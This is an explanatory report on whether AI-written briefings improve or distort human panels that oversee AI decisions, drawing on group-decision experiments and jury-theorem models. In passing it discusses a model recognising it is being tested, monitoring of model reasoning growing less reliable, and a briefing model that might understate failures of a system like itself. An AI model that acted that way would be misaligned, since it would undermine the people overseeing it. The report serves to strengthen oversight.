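# Do AI-Prepared Briefings Improve or Distort Human Panels That Oversee AI Decisions?

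## What AI briefings do for oversight panels, and what is in dispute

Organisations that let AI systems make or shape consequential decisions usually want people to check those systems. A panel is a group of people who do this checking together, discussing a case and reaching one decision or recommendation. Panels now often face more evidence than their members can read. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write, summarise and converse, can cut that evidence down to a few pages. Panel members read this shorter text, called a briefing, in place of some or all of the original evidence.

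Committees relied on briefings long before LLMs existed, and the staff who wrote them left things out too. LLMs make it practical to produce a briefing for every case. They also move the choice of what members see from a colleague to a system that may resemble the one under review. People disagree about how this affects the panel's judgement. A briefing could bring out facts that members would otherwise miss, or it could lead every member to consider the same facts in the same way.

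In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of an AI system as people deliberately monitoring the system, and intervening when they see reason to, in order to reduce the risks of its use. Their definition allows for technological support, so a panel that works from an AI briefing still performs human oversight. They would judge the effectiveness of that oversight separately, by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

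### Three panels

People in the United Kingdom can appeal to a tribunal if they dispute a decision on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. In one such case, the panel consisted of a judge, a medical member and a disability member, who each brought a different kind of knowledge. If software decided these claims, a tribunal that heard appeals against its refusals would oversee AI decisions one case at a time. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of an automated welfare system that reviews claimants' documents. Such a system should alert a person when income records conflict with the declared income, or when a claimant's hardship is not documented.

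A hospital committee oversees whole AI tools. According to *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025), it should screen proposed uses, check new software for regulatory approval, security and fit with other systems, and keep monitoring it after deployment. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiology governance committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a hospital body that reviews failures of clinical AI and is independent of the tools' developers and vendors. A briefing from the vendor's own model would somewhat weaken that independence.

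The third case is a company board that decides whether to release a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel that can halt releases it finds unsafe. Its members in 2024 also included a technology founder, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would join the committee. That same month, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI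 holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Why members cannot read everything

Duke's health system runs an LLM platform that searches and summarises patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that clinicians had created 752 reusable tasks on the platform and run them 15,322 times by the end of the study period. The platform logs every run with its response, citations, cost and any user feedback. Reading every response would take a committee member about 255 hours at one minute each, and Duke does not require it. When a task is approved for use across the health system, software checks facts and consistency, an LLM audits the outputs, and the governance body receives the major findings. Only two tasks had reached that stage, but for those two the committee already learns about the record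 through an AI audit.

Boards of AI companies face a different kind of volume. Developers release new models with a "system card", a long report on the model's tests and risks. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to page 210. An earlier card was 319 pages long, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a reviewer who regularly reads these documents admitted to skipping parts of it. The cards themselves summarize larger bodies of material. One simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which would take 22 working weeks to review at a minute each.

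OpenAI also published a seven-point *Safety overview* (2026) of the same model. It was written for the public, and OpenAI does not present it as the work of an AI, but it is a real example of a page or two standing in for a very long file. The overview includes bad news, such as its fifth point, that OpenAI's monitoring of the model's reasoning has become less reliable. Its third point reports that in the 54,000-task simulation, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. The matching point in the full card, which OpenAI revised several times that month, also refers readers to the limits of its alignment evaluations, including "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested. The overview gives the result without this caveat, so a committee member who had only the overview would miss one of the main reasons to doubt it.

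### Three kinds of AI help

An AI can help a panel before it meets, while it talks, or at the moment of decision.

A panel receives its briefing before it meets. Governments already use AI to prepare this kind of material, though mostly for single officials and judges. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that decision-makers in British asylum cases read an AI summary of the claimant's interview. Scottish Legal News (2026) reported a planned trial in which AI would analyse case material for Crown Court judges in England.

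During the meeting, help comes from a facilitator, a person or AI that steers the discussion by summarising, prompting quiet members or raising objections. An AI facilitator can work from what the members say without having read the file.

When a panel is about to decide, an AI can recommend an outcome, such as upholding a refusal, keeping a tool or delaying a release. The EDPS warns that the person who formally decides may in practice be choosing within a course of action the system has already laid out. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement.

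These kinds of help overlap. The EDPS points out that decision-support software determines which data are relevant before it produces any advice, and an LLM does the same when it writes a summary. A briefing that opens with "The tool performed within expected limits" is already close to a recommendation. Designers who want to separate summaries from recommendations can use evidence-only assistance, in which the AI shows sources and quotations but withholds its own reasoning and verdict. Even then, the AI chooses which passages to show.

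Two hazards, anchoring and over-reliance, recur in studies of these briefings, and people often confuse them. Anchoring occurs when a figure, verdict or framing that someone sees first influences their later judgement. A panel member who first reads that a tool is 94% accurate may judge its next error more leniently, even if the figure is correct. Over-reliance means following an AI's output when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. A member over-relies on a briefing if it states that nobody has reported an incident and the member remembers one but lets the matter drop. Correcting a briefing's errors would reduce over-reliance but could leave anchoring unchanged.

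### What a briefing could reveal or hide

Panels exist partly because their members know different things. Shared information is what every member knows before the discussion, and unshared information is what only one or some members know. File facts are those in the case documents, while members' own knowledge comes from experience or expertise and appears in no document. An LLM that reads the file can put any file fact into a briefing, but it can include members' own knowledge only if somebody provides it.

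In an invented example, a three-member hospital committee must decide whether to keep an AI system that flags brain scans for bleeding. All three members know three facts in its favour: it shortens the wait for urgent scans, it met its accuracy target in the vendor's test, and it costs less than planned. Each member also knows two facts against it that the others don't, one from the part of the file they happened to read and one from their own work.

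| Member | Against, from the file | Against, from own knowledge | This member's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | An audit annex lists missed small bleeds | Colleagues no longer double-check scans that the system clears | 3 for, 2 against |
| Safety officer | Two incident reports describe late diagnoses | Ward staff rarely report near misses | 3 for, 2 against |
| Data specialist | Logs show lower accuracy since a scanner upgrade | A neighbouring hospital dropped the system | 3 for, 2 against |

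If every fact carries equal weight, each member sees three reasons to keep the system and two to drop it, so a vote without discussion would be unanimous for keeping it. Together, however, the members hold three facts for keeping it and six against. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a task in which the information every member has favours a wrong option but the members' combined information favours the right one.

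The pattern needs no fine tuning. With $n$ members, $s$ shared facts in favour and $u$ unshared facts against in each member's hands, a hidden profile arises whenever

$$u < s < nu.$$

In the example, this is 2 < 3 < 6. With five members instead of three, any number of shared facts from three to nine would mislead every member in the same way. So a larger panel holds more knowledge but can also be unanimously wrong in more ways.

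Some people expect briefings to solve this problem. Suppose an LLM reads the whole file and lists every fact in it, three in favour of the system and three against. Each member adds the one unfavourable fact they know from working life and now counts three in favour and four against. All of them then lean towards dropping the system before the discussion starts, without anyone having to be brave or talkative. The discussion can still bring the count to three in favour and six against.

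The rival expectation is homogenisation, a loss of variety in what panel members notice, weigh or conclude. Suppose this time that the briefing keeps the headline results but drops the audit annex, the incident reports and the logs, and that members read it in place of the file. Each member now has three facts for keeping the system and one against. Even if they pool everything they know, they reach only three against three, because none of them has seen the facts the briefing left out. Without a briefing, the three members read different parts of the file and could fill each other's gaps through discussion, but discussion cannot recover facts that all of them missed.

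A complete briefing could also homogenise discussion, though less noticeably. Members may take it for the full list of what matters and keep their own knowledge to themselves. The committee would then debate six facts, three on each side, without anyone mentioning that the radiologists have stopped double-checking. Both expectations can therefore hold for the same briefing, with members discussing more facts from the file and less of what they were appointed to contribute. The definitions don't settle which effect is larger. That depends on how much of the relevant knowledge is in the documents, what the LLM leaves out of them, and how members treat the briefing.

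### How to tell whether a briefing helped

Studies of briefings and their relatives measure four different outcomes, and a result on one of them says little about the others.

- How many relevant facts the panel raises. In the example a researcher could go through a transcript of the meeting and count how many of the nine come up.
- How members weigh those facts. A committee may mention the late diagnoses, spend a minute on them, and then give the savings half an hour. The equal weights in the example were a convenience, and real facts seldom have them.
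- How independent members' views remain. Three members who agree after reading different evidence support a conclusion far better than three who agree after reading the same paragraph. Researchers can look at the spread of private judgements before the discussion, or at whether members make the same mistakes.
- Whether the decision is right. An experimenter who wrote the case knows the answer. A panel that must decide whether a model is safe to release usually has no answer key, and may not get one for years.

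Gaube and colleagues similarly hold that successful monitoring requires overseers to have access to the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. A good briefing mostly helps overseers notice information, while a bad one does most of its harm by leaving out facts, which overseers then can't notice or interpret.

Direct evidence on panels that oversee AI is thin. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that even for hospitals, where the literature offers dozens of governance frameworks, working examples with data remain rare. Most of what researchers know comes from related settings: groups that solve invented cases, individuals who make judgements with an AI's help, ethics boards and courts that rely on someone else's reading of the material, peer reviewers, and government caseworkers. How well each kind of evidence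 carries over to oversight panels depends on whether the participants had knowledge of their own or only the facts the experimenters gave them, whether they talked to each other, and whether they could go back to the original documents.

It also matters whether an oversight panel has any power. The EDPS recounts that when England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its External Advisory Group could not alter how the algorithm was applied. A better briefing would not have given the group that power.

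The LLM that writes a briefing may be the system under review or a closely related model, a situation with hardly any counterpart in similar settings. Anthropic's card for its September 2026 models already contains a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment" among the evidence about whether a Claude model behaves well. An experiment in which an AI summarises a job applicant's file can reveal a good deal about omission and anchoring, but not whether an LLM understates the failures of a model like itself.

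## Theory: what happens when every member reads the same briefing

Each of the two rival expectations about briefings is based on a simple mathematical model. The first model describes which facts come up in a discussion, and the second describes how often a majority vote is right. The probabilities below are illustrative and do not come from any real panel. They show which quantities matter and roughly how much.

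### Which facts come up

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, treated a discussion as a sample from what the members know. People rarely say everything they know in a meeting. The more members have come across a fact, the more likely it is that at least one of them remembers it and mentions it. Stasser and Titus put this in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. If each of the $k$ members who hold a fact mentions it with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all of them stay silent with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the fact comes up with probability

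$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each member of a five-person panel independently mentions a fact they hold with probability $p = 0.3$, a fact that all five hold comes up 83% of the time, because $1-0.7^5 = 0.83$. A fact that only one member holds comes up 30% of the time. The model assumes no bias or secrecy, and the shared fact comes up more often because more members can mention it.

Now suppose a briefing gives the lone fact to everyone with probability 0.8. The fact then comes up with probability

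$$0.8 \times 0.83 + 0.2 \times 0.30 \approx 0.73.$$

That is a big improvement on 30%, but the second term applies only if one member has still read the fact in the file when the briefing omits it. If members read the briefing instead of the file, nobody knows an omitted fact, and the probability is 67%.

| Members who would hold the fact without a briefing | No briefing | Briefing as well as the file | Briefing instead of the file |
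|---|---|---|---|
| One, from the file | 30% | 73% | 67% |
| Three, from the file | 66% | 80% | 67% |
| All five, from the file | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| One, from own knowledge | 30% | 30% or less | 30% or less |

So a briefing that replaces the file helps most with obscure facts and does harm with facts that everyone would have seen anyway. The table's first row probably overstates the benefit, since an LLM may well omit obscure facts more often than prominent ones. But the briefing still helps with the lone fact as long as it includes that fact more than 36% of the time (0.30 divided by 0.83).

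The facts in the last row limit what a briefing can do, because they are not in the file. The formula also treats each fact separately, so it ignores the possibility that file facts crowd out members' own knowledge when meeting time is fixed. In the earlier example, the three members of a hospital committee together held three facts for keeping a brain-scan system and six against. With $p = 0.3$, about 3.8 of the nine facts should come up without a briefing, and 4.8 after a complete one. If the meeting only has time for 3.8 and every fact becomes proportionally less likely to come up, the expected number from members' own knowledge falls modestly, from 0.9 to 0.7. The loss would be larger if members treated the briefing as the agenda and became reluctant to go beyond it. If $p$ for their own knowledge fell to 0.1, the expected number would be 0.3.

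Stasser and Titus included a second bias. Members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because these come to mind more easily and partly because people in a debate expect each other to argue for a side. Suppose committee members mention a fact that supports their preference with probability 0.4 and one that opposes it with probability 0.2. Without a briefing, all three start out in favour of the system, and the discussion should contain about 2.4 favourable facts and 1.2 unfavourable ones. The complete briefing gives members more facts and turns all three against the system before they meet, which changes the expected numbers to 1.5 and 3.6.

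A slanted briefing would have the same double effect in the wrong direction. Stasser and Titus also suggested that groups search their information more thoroughly when members disagree at the start. A briefing that leads every member to the same view before the meeting removes that disagreement. Experiments have since tested these predictions.

### How often the majority is right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the result now called the jury theorem. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

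For five members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

$$0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

Independence is the difficult condition to meet, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes if something influences them all, such as a misleading witness report. A shared briefing is one such influence.

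A standard model of common influence includes an "opinion leader" who does not vote. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) traces the idea to Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989). Each voter follows the leader with probability $\pi$ and otherwise uses their own judgement. As an example, we treat the briefing as the leader, set $\pi = 0.5$, and assume the briefing points to the right option 80% of the time.

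- When the briefing is right, a member is right by following it (0.5) or by judging correctly alone (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35). That makes 0.85 per member, and a majority of five is right 97.3% of the time.
- When the briefing is wrong, a member is right only by judging correctly alone, with probability 0.35. The majority is then right 23.5% of the time.
- Overall, the majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.235 = 0.826.

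Each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the panel's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 82.6%. Five independent members at 75% would reach 89.6%, so the members' better accuracy adds about six points and their shared errors subtract about seven.

To find the accuracy $b$ at which the briefing breaks even, solve

$$0.973\,b + 0.235\,(1-b) = 0.837,$$

which gives $b \approx 0.815$. A briefing can therefore be right considerably more often than any of its readers and still make the panel worse. An evaluator who tested it on members one at a time would miss this completely.

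The effect depends heavily on the size of the panel. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the number of members.

| Panel size | No briefing | With the briefing | Accuracy the briefing needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 82.2% | 94.4% |

A three-member tribunal gains a little accuracy, while a panel of fifteen loses almost 13 points. As the panel grows further, its accuracy falls towards 80%, the accuracy of the briefing. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which many voters follow one source, so the group's decision reproduces that source and extra voters add little. Oversight panels are often small, so I would not read the fifteen-member row as a forecast for them.

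How strongly members lean on the briefing matters as much as its accuracy. Karge shows that large groups still approach certainty of being right if $\pi$ stays below $\Delta p/(1+\Delta p)$, where $\Delta p$ is the margin by which members, judging alone, favour the right option over the wrong one. Here the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the limit is about 0.29. Below it, even a wrong briefing leaves each member more likely right than wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version, that shared errors keep a majority's error rate above some fixed level, however large the committee, exactly when shared circumstances can push the whole committee below chance. If the five members follow the briefing one time in five instead of half the time, the panel is right 84.8% of the time, more often than the panel without a briefing.

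People may find it hard to give a shared briefing as little weight as they should. In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) studied committees whose members each receive a private signal and all see the same public signal. They say their model covers shared briefing materials. In their laboratory experiment at the University of Edinburgh, committees voted on which of two boxes held a prize. Private signals were right 65% of the time and the public signal 70%. When the two conflicted, members of a fifteen-person committee should have voted with their private signal about 97% of the time. They did so 31% of the time, and every majority decision matched the public signal. These committees were right in 70.0% of rounds, compared with 82.8% for committees with no public signal. Among seven-person committees, the public signal made no significant difference.

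Many participants did not realize that the committee would do better by voting on its private signals. When asked whether a computer should cast the committee's votes by the fifteen private signals or by the public signal alone, only 18 of 45 chose the first option, which would have been right 89% of the time. The experiment was far from a real panel, since participants had nothing to read and could not talk. But they knew exactly how accurate each signal was, which a panel with an AI briefing usually doesn't.

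A shared briefing also makes agreement weaker evidence that the panel is right. For independent voters, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with margin $d$ is right as $1/(1+(q/p)^d)$, where $p$ is each voter's accuracy and $q = 1-p$. By this formula, a 5–0 vote among members who are each right 70% of the time is correct with probability 98.6%. With the briefing from the worked example, that probability drops to 93.9%. The panel is unanimously wrong in about one case in 43 with the briefing, compared with one in 412 without it.

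### Briefings also inform, and panels also talk

In the opinion-leader model, members either copy the briefing's verdict or ignore it, but a good briefing should also help them reason. If it raises the accuracy of members' own judgement from 70% to 75%, and everything else stays the same, the five-member panel's accuracy reaches 84.2%. Raising members' own accuracy to a little over 73% is enough to break even, which seems achievable for a competent summary.

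Even without a verdict, a briefing remains a common influence on every member. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) model jurors who independently interpret a shared body of evidence. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. A briefing that leaves out the incident reports would mislead a large committee of careful, independent readers just as it would mislead one reader.

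Whether an AI briefing helps a panel depends on what it replaces. Panels without one also face a ceiling because their members share training, documents and often a staff note, so the 83.7% in the example overstates their accuracy. If the five members had relied on a staff note in the same way, and the note was right 75% of the time, their majority would have been right 78.9% of the time. Replacing the note with an AI briefing that is right 80% of the time would raise that to 82.6%.

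Voting models also leave out discussion. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model it by giving each member some probability of sharing each piece of evidence and the others some probability of absorbing it. The sharing step has the same form as the sampling model. In their simulations, mostly with nine people and five pieces of evidence, discussion usually improved majority decisions. Without discussion, their guarantee that a large group approaches the best achievable accuracy requires each member to have roughly an 87% chance of holding each of the five pieces. That chance can start much lower with discussion if members absorb well what others share. This is encouraging for panels whose members can't read everything.

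Discussion did harm in some cases, always by giving a few widely spread pieces of evidence too much influence. This happened, for example, when members shared little but readily absorbed what others shared, or when some evidence was far easier to share than the rest. A briefing could easily create the second situation, because anyone can quote a line from its first page, while a radiologist may need several minutes to explain why colleagues have stopped double-checking scans.

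Yet sharing evidence widely is not bad in itself. Dietrich and Spiekermann use an index to measure how unevenly evidence is spread, and for the hospital committee it is 0.5 both without a briefing and with a complete one. Without a briefing, three facts are known to everyone and six to one member each. With the complete briefing, six are known to everyone and three to one member each. The briefing improves the mix of shared facts, because the three that everyone knew without it all favoured the system, whereas the six in the briefing are evenly split.

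Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish the "efficiency gap", the loss from using available evidence badly, from the "information gap", the loss from evidence that nobody holds. In their basic model, discussion can narrow only the efficiency gap. A briefing can narrow both if members read it alongside the file, but if they read it instead of the file, it may widen the information gap while it narrows the efficiency gap.

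### The same model behind many panels

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) analyses two firms that can both use one shared algorithm to choose among candidates. If both use it, their decisions can become worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their own evaluations case by case and nothing unusual goes wrong. When the algorithm underrates a good candidate, neither firm makes a separate evaluation that could correct the mistake.

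For oversight panels, the equivalent of the overlooked candidate is an overlooked failure. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI system, and each committee's briefing has a 0.2 probability of omitting a certain kind of incident. If the omissions are independent, all ten committees miss it about once in ten million times. If one LLM writes all ten briefings, and they either all include the incident or all omit it, all ten committees miss it one time in five.

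The theoretical results are mixed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market with advice and finds no grave risk there, but it leaves the question open for other models, including the 2021 model. A hiring market is also a loose analogy for a panel, since firms compete for candidates and panel members make one decision together.

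*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) offers a reply that applies better to panels. A single algorithm could pool the information that many separate algorithms would have used and apply all of it to every decision. Similarly, several models could read a panel's file separately, and one briefing could combine their findings. If three models each omit a given fact with probability 0.2, independently of one another, all three omit it less than 1% of the time. Alternatively, each member could receive a briefing from a different model. Under the assumptions of the voting example, five briefings with independent errors would raise the panel's accuracy to 89.6%. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) adds that some forms of negative correlation can strengthen a majority further, which might be a reason to have the models search for different things. All of this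 assumes that different LLMs make different errors, which measurements of AI reviews give reason to doubt.

A panel that oversees AI has the most difficulty when its briefing tends to be wrong in the same cases as the system under review. Suppose the system fails in 20% of cases. The briefing is right 90% of the time when the system did well, but only 40% of the time when it failed, because the model that wrote the briefing shares the system's blind spots. Overall, the briefing is right 80% of the time and the five-member panel is right 82.6% of the time. But the panel recognises only 53% of the failures, whereas independent members with no briefing would recognise 84%. Oversight therefore depends on how accurate the briefing is when the system fails, which an average over all cases can hide.

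## Experiments on groups whose members hold different facts

Stasser and Titus tested their predictions on psychology students at Miami University in Ohio. Each student read about three invented candidates for student body president and privately named a favourite. The students then handed the descriptions back and met in groups of four to pick a winner. The experimenters made candidate A the best, with eight attractive points and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four attractive points and eight neutral ones. All three candidates had four drawbacks.

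In some groups every member read all 48 points, while in others each member read only some of them. In one version, each member read all four of A's drawbacks but only two of its eight attractive points, and all four of B's attractive points but only one of its drawbacks. Together, the four members still had all 48 points. Of the 18 groups whose members had each read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups whose members had each read only some of the points, 18% did, although the experimenters had warned all the students that others might know things they didn't.

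In the version just described, discussion made the students' judgment slightly worse, raising the share who preferred B from 61% to 75%. The students also wrote down what they remembered before and after they met. The discussion had mostly refreshed their memory of the winner's attractive points, which nearly all of them had known from the start. Seven groups with scattered facts chose A, but each happened to include at least two members who had favoured A beforehand.

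Many researchers repeated the experiment with other cases. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies in a meta-analysis and found that groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later group experiment, cites their main result that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. The figure probably compares odds. If 80% of fully informed groups chose correctly, odds eight times lower would mean that about 33% of hidden-profile groups did, whereas a literal eighth would be 10%.

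The meta-analysis also related decision quality to two features of the discussion. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports correlations of 0.56 for how much of the unshared information a group brought up and 0.25 for how far it concentrated on that information. Mentioning a fact seems to matter more than dwelling on it. That favours briefings, which can show every member a fact from the file but can't make the panel discuss it at length. However, the correlations don't establish cause, and better groups may simply do both things well.

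### Why groups miss the better option

Part of the explanation is that shared facts are more likely to come up in the sampling model. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave half of the information to everyone and divided the rest among the members. The groups talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Adding members doesn't reliably help. According to the heart-rate paper, larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, without necessarily raising more unshared ones.

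Sampling is only part of the problem, so a complete briefing would not fully solve it. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested this without having participants hold a discussion. Each participant read some facts about a hiring decision, and then read the record of a discussion in which the members had exchanged every fact. Most of those whose first facts were misleading still failed to choose the right candidate. A second experiment traced this to how participants evaluated the facts, as they thought better of information that supported their first choice than of information that contradicted it.

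This can happen even when people are neither stubborn nor dishonest. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, suggest that people accept a fact with little thought if it fits their view but examine it if it doesn't, which makes them more likely to find fault with it.

A third cause is that people trust facts that others can confirm, an effect psychologists call social validation. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, found that shared facts had an advantage over unshared ones, and that facts in line with a person's preference had a separate advantage.

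Faulmüller and colleagues compared the influence of a person's first preference with the influence of other members confirming facts. Some students formed a preference for candidate C, then read a discussion in which the other members kept confirming facts that favoured B. The full set of facts favoured A. Of these students, 58% stayed with C, 19% moved to B and 23% chose A, so the first preference was clearly the stronger influence.

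A shared briefing would still lead members to trust its contents more than facts only one of them knows. They can all confirm what the briefing says, but no one else can confirm the radiologist's report that colleagues have stopped double-checking scans. Members may also hear the same line from the briefing four times and count it as four separate pieces of evidence. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to people not correcting for repetition, although repetition on its own did little harm in the next experiment.

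### All the facts and still the wrong choice

In their second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues used 45 facts about three candidates for a professorship. They split the facts into three overlapping lists, each of which made the wrong candidate look best, and varied how people received the information.

| What participants received | Who decided | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One complete list | 15 individuals | 87% |
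| All three partial lists at once | 18 individuals | 78% |
| One partial list, then a first choice, then the other two lists | 16 individuals | 25% |
| One partial list each, then a first choice, then a discussion | 15 groups of three | 7% |

The individuals in the 25% row had every fact on paper and as much time as they wanted. The experimenters had told them that one candidate was clearly the best and promised cinema vouchers for identifying that candidate. Unlike the people who scored 78%, they had settled on a favourite after the first list. They had also received that list as "your information", which may have made them value it more. The samples are small, but the difference in scores is too large to attribute to chance.

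Faulmüller and colleagues then worked out how groups of such people would do if they exchanged every fact perfectly. Suppose each of three members has a 25% chance of recognising the right candidate. By majority vote, the group is right with probability

$$3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75 + 0.25^3 \approx 0.16.$$

If one member who sees the answer always convinces the other two, the probability that the group succeeds is $1-0.75^3 \approx 0.58$, so about four groups in ten would fail even with perfect discussion.

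This is the most important finding in the hidden-profile literature for briefings, because even a complete and accurate briefing can arrive too late. A committee member who has already come to like the system after reading the vendor's announcement, or the first third of the file, is in the same position as the people who scored 25%. Had that member read a complete briefing first, they would be closer to the people who scored 87%.

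The order can also mislead the panel. A slanted briefing that members read first corresponds to the misleading first list, and the full file corresponds to the other two. If this experiment carries over to panels, members would read the original documents with a preference already in place. Keeping the originals available, which organisations often offer as an answer to worries about AI summaries, would then be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

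### What helped

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, conclude from 25 years of this research that a remedy has to improve both how groups discuss information and how they process it. Disagreement before the discussion seems to improve both somewhat. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 three-person groups a hiring case with four candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups whose members started with different favourites did better, even when all those favourites were wrong, and better still when one member favoured the right candidate.

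Not every kind of disagreement improves a group's decisions. Stasser and Titus also tried groups in which two members leaned towards B and two towards C. Only 12% of those groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose members all leaned towards B. The difference could be chance, but it wasn't an improvement. Assigning people a side doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had each member argue for one candidate. The groups discussed more facts, both shared and unshared, but Nicholson and colleagues report that their decisions were no better. A devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours, did improve decisions in an experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), *Uncovering hidden profiles*. It also caused more personal conflict, which may be a bigger problem for a committee that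 meets every month than for a group of students.

An easier remedy is to discuss facts before preferences. Nicholson and colleagues describe two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010). In one, people learned what other members supposedly preferred before they looked at the facts, and 28% solved the case, compared with 61% of people who heard nothing about the others. In the other, real groups that exchanged facts first were right 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that exchanged preferences first. A chair who opens a meeting by asking each member which way they lean is therefore probably making a mistake.

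Panels benefit when members arrive with different views, but members who have committed to a view evaluate later facts less fairly. Asking everyone to write down a verdict before the meeting would preserve the disagreement but also entrench it. Asking members to write down the facts they consider important might keep more of the benefit with less of the bias, though none of these experiments tried it.

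Nicholson and colleagues list two other measures that improved both the exchange of information and the decisions:

- Members knew who was the expert on what, in a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum. The disability benefit tribunal has this built in.
- Groups ranked all the options instead of naming only a winner, in a 1996 experiment by Hollingshead. A hospital committee could rank keeping, restricting and withdrawing an AI tool, which would oblige it to discuss the option that nobody favoured at first.

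Nicholson and colleagues added their own remedy, in which groups imagine that their decision has turned out badly and look for the reasons. It improved both information sharing and the decision. In an earlier experiment, accountability to an outside audience had improved neither. The lack of improvement is discouraging for oversight panels, since organisations often rely on accountability to keep them careful.

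### Forgetting and the written record

In most of these experiments, participants handed back their information sheets before the discussion. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, argue that psychologists have therefore mistaken a memory problem for a discussion problem. They repeated the Stasser and Titus design with simpler facts. Each candidate was rated positive, neutral or negative on 16 characteristics, such as military service. A group earned a dollar for each positive rating of the candidate it chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one.

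Groups chose the best candidate in 2 of 18 attempts when they worked from memory and in all 12 attempts when they kept their sheets. Without the sheets, students remembered about a third of their ratings. Lightle and colleagues calculated that they needed to remember at least 58% to have an even chance of choosing the best candidate. The same students had already played three rounds from memory before they could keep their sheets, so practice may have helped a little.

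A second experiment reduced the number of ratings each student had to remember to 12, and students then remembered 85% correctly. If groups had shared everything their members remembered, they should have chosen the best candidate 78% of the time, but they did so only 35% of the time. Lightle and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to memory errors. When a student misremembered a rating that others had also seen, the others corrected it in 124 of 141 cases. Nobody could correct a mistake about a rating that only one student had seen, and because those ratings were the ones that favoured the best candidate, uncorrected mistakes mostly hurt that candidate. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have been right 67% of the time if they had been able to correct both kinds of mistake equally often.

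This favors any written briefing that members can keep in front of them, because they don't have to remember the facts in the file. Ordinary notes have the same benefit, so using an AI adds to it only when the file is too long for notes. Having a 300-page file on the table is little help to someone who has a few minutes to find one sentence in it.

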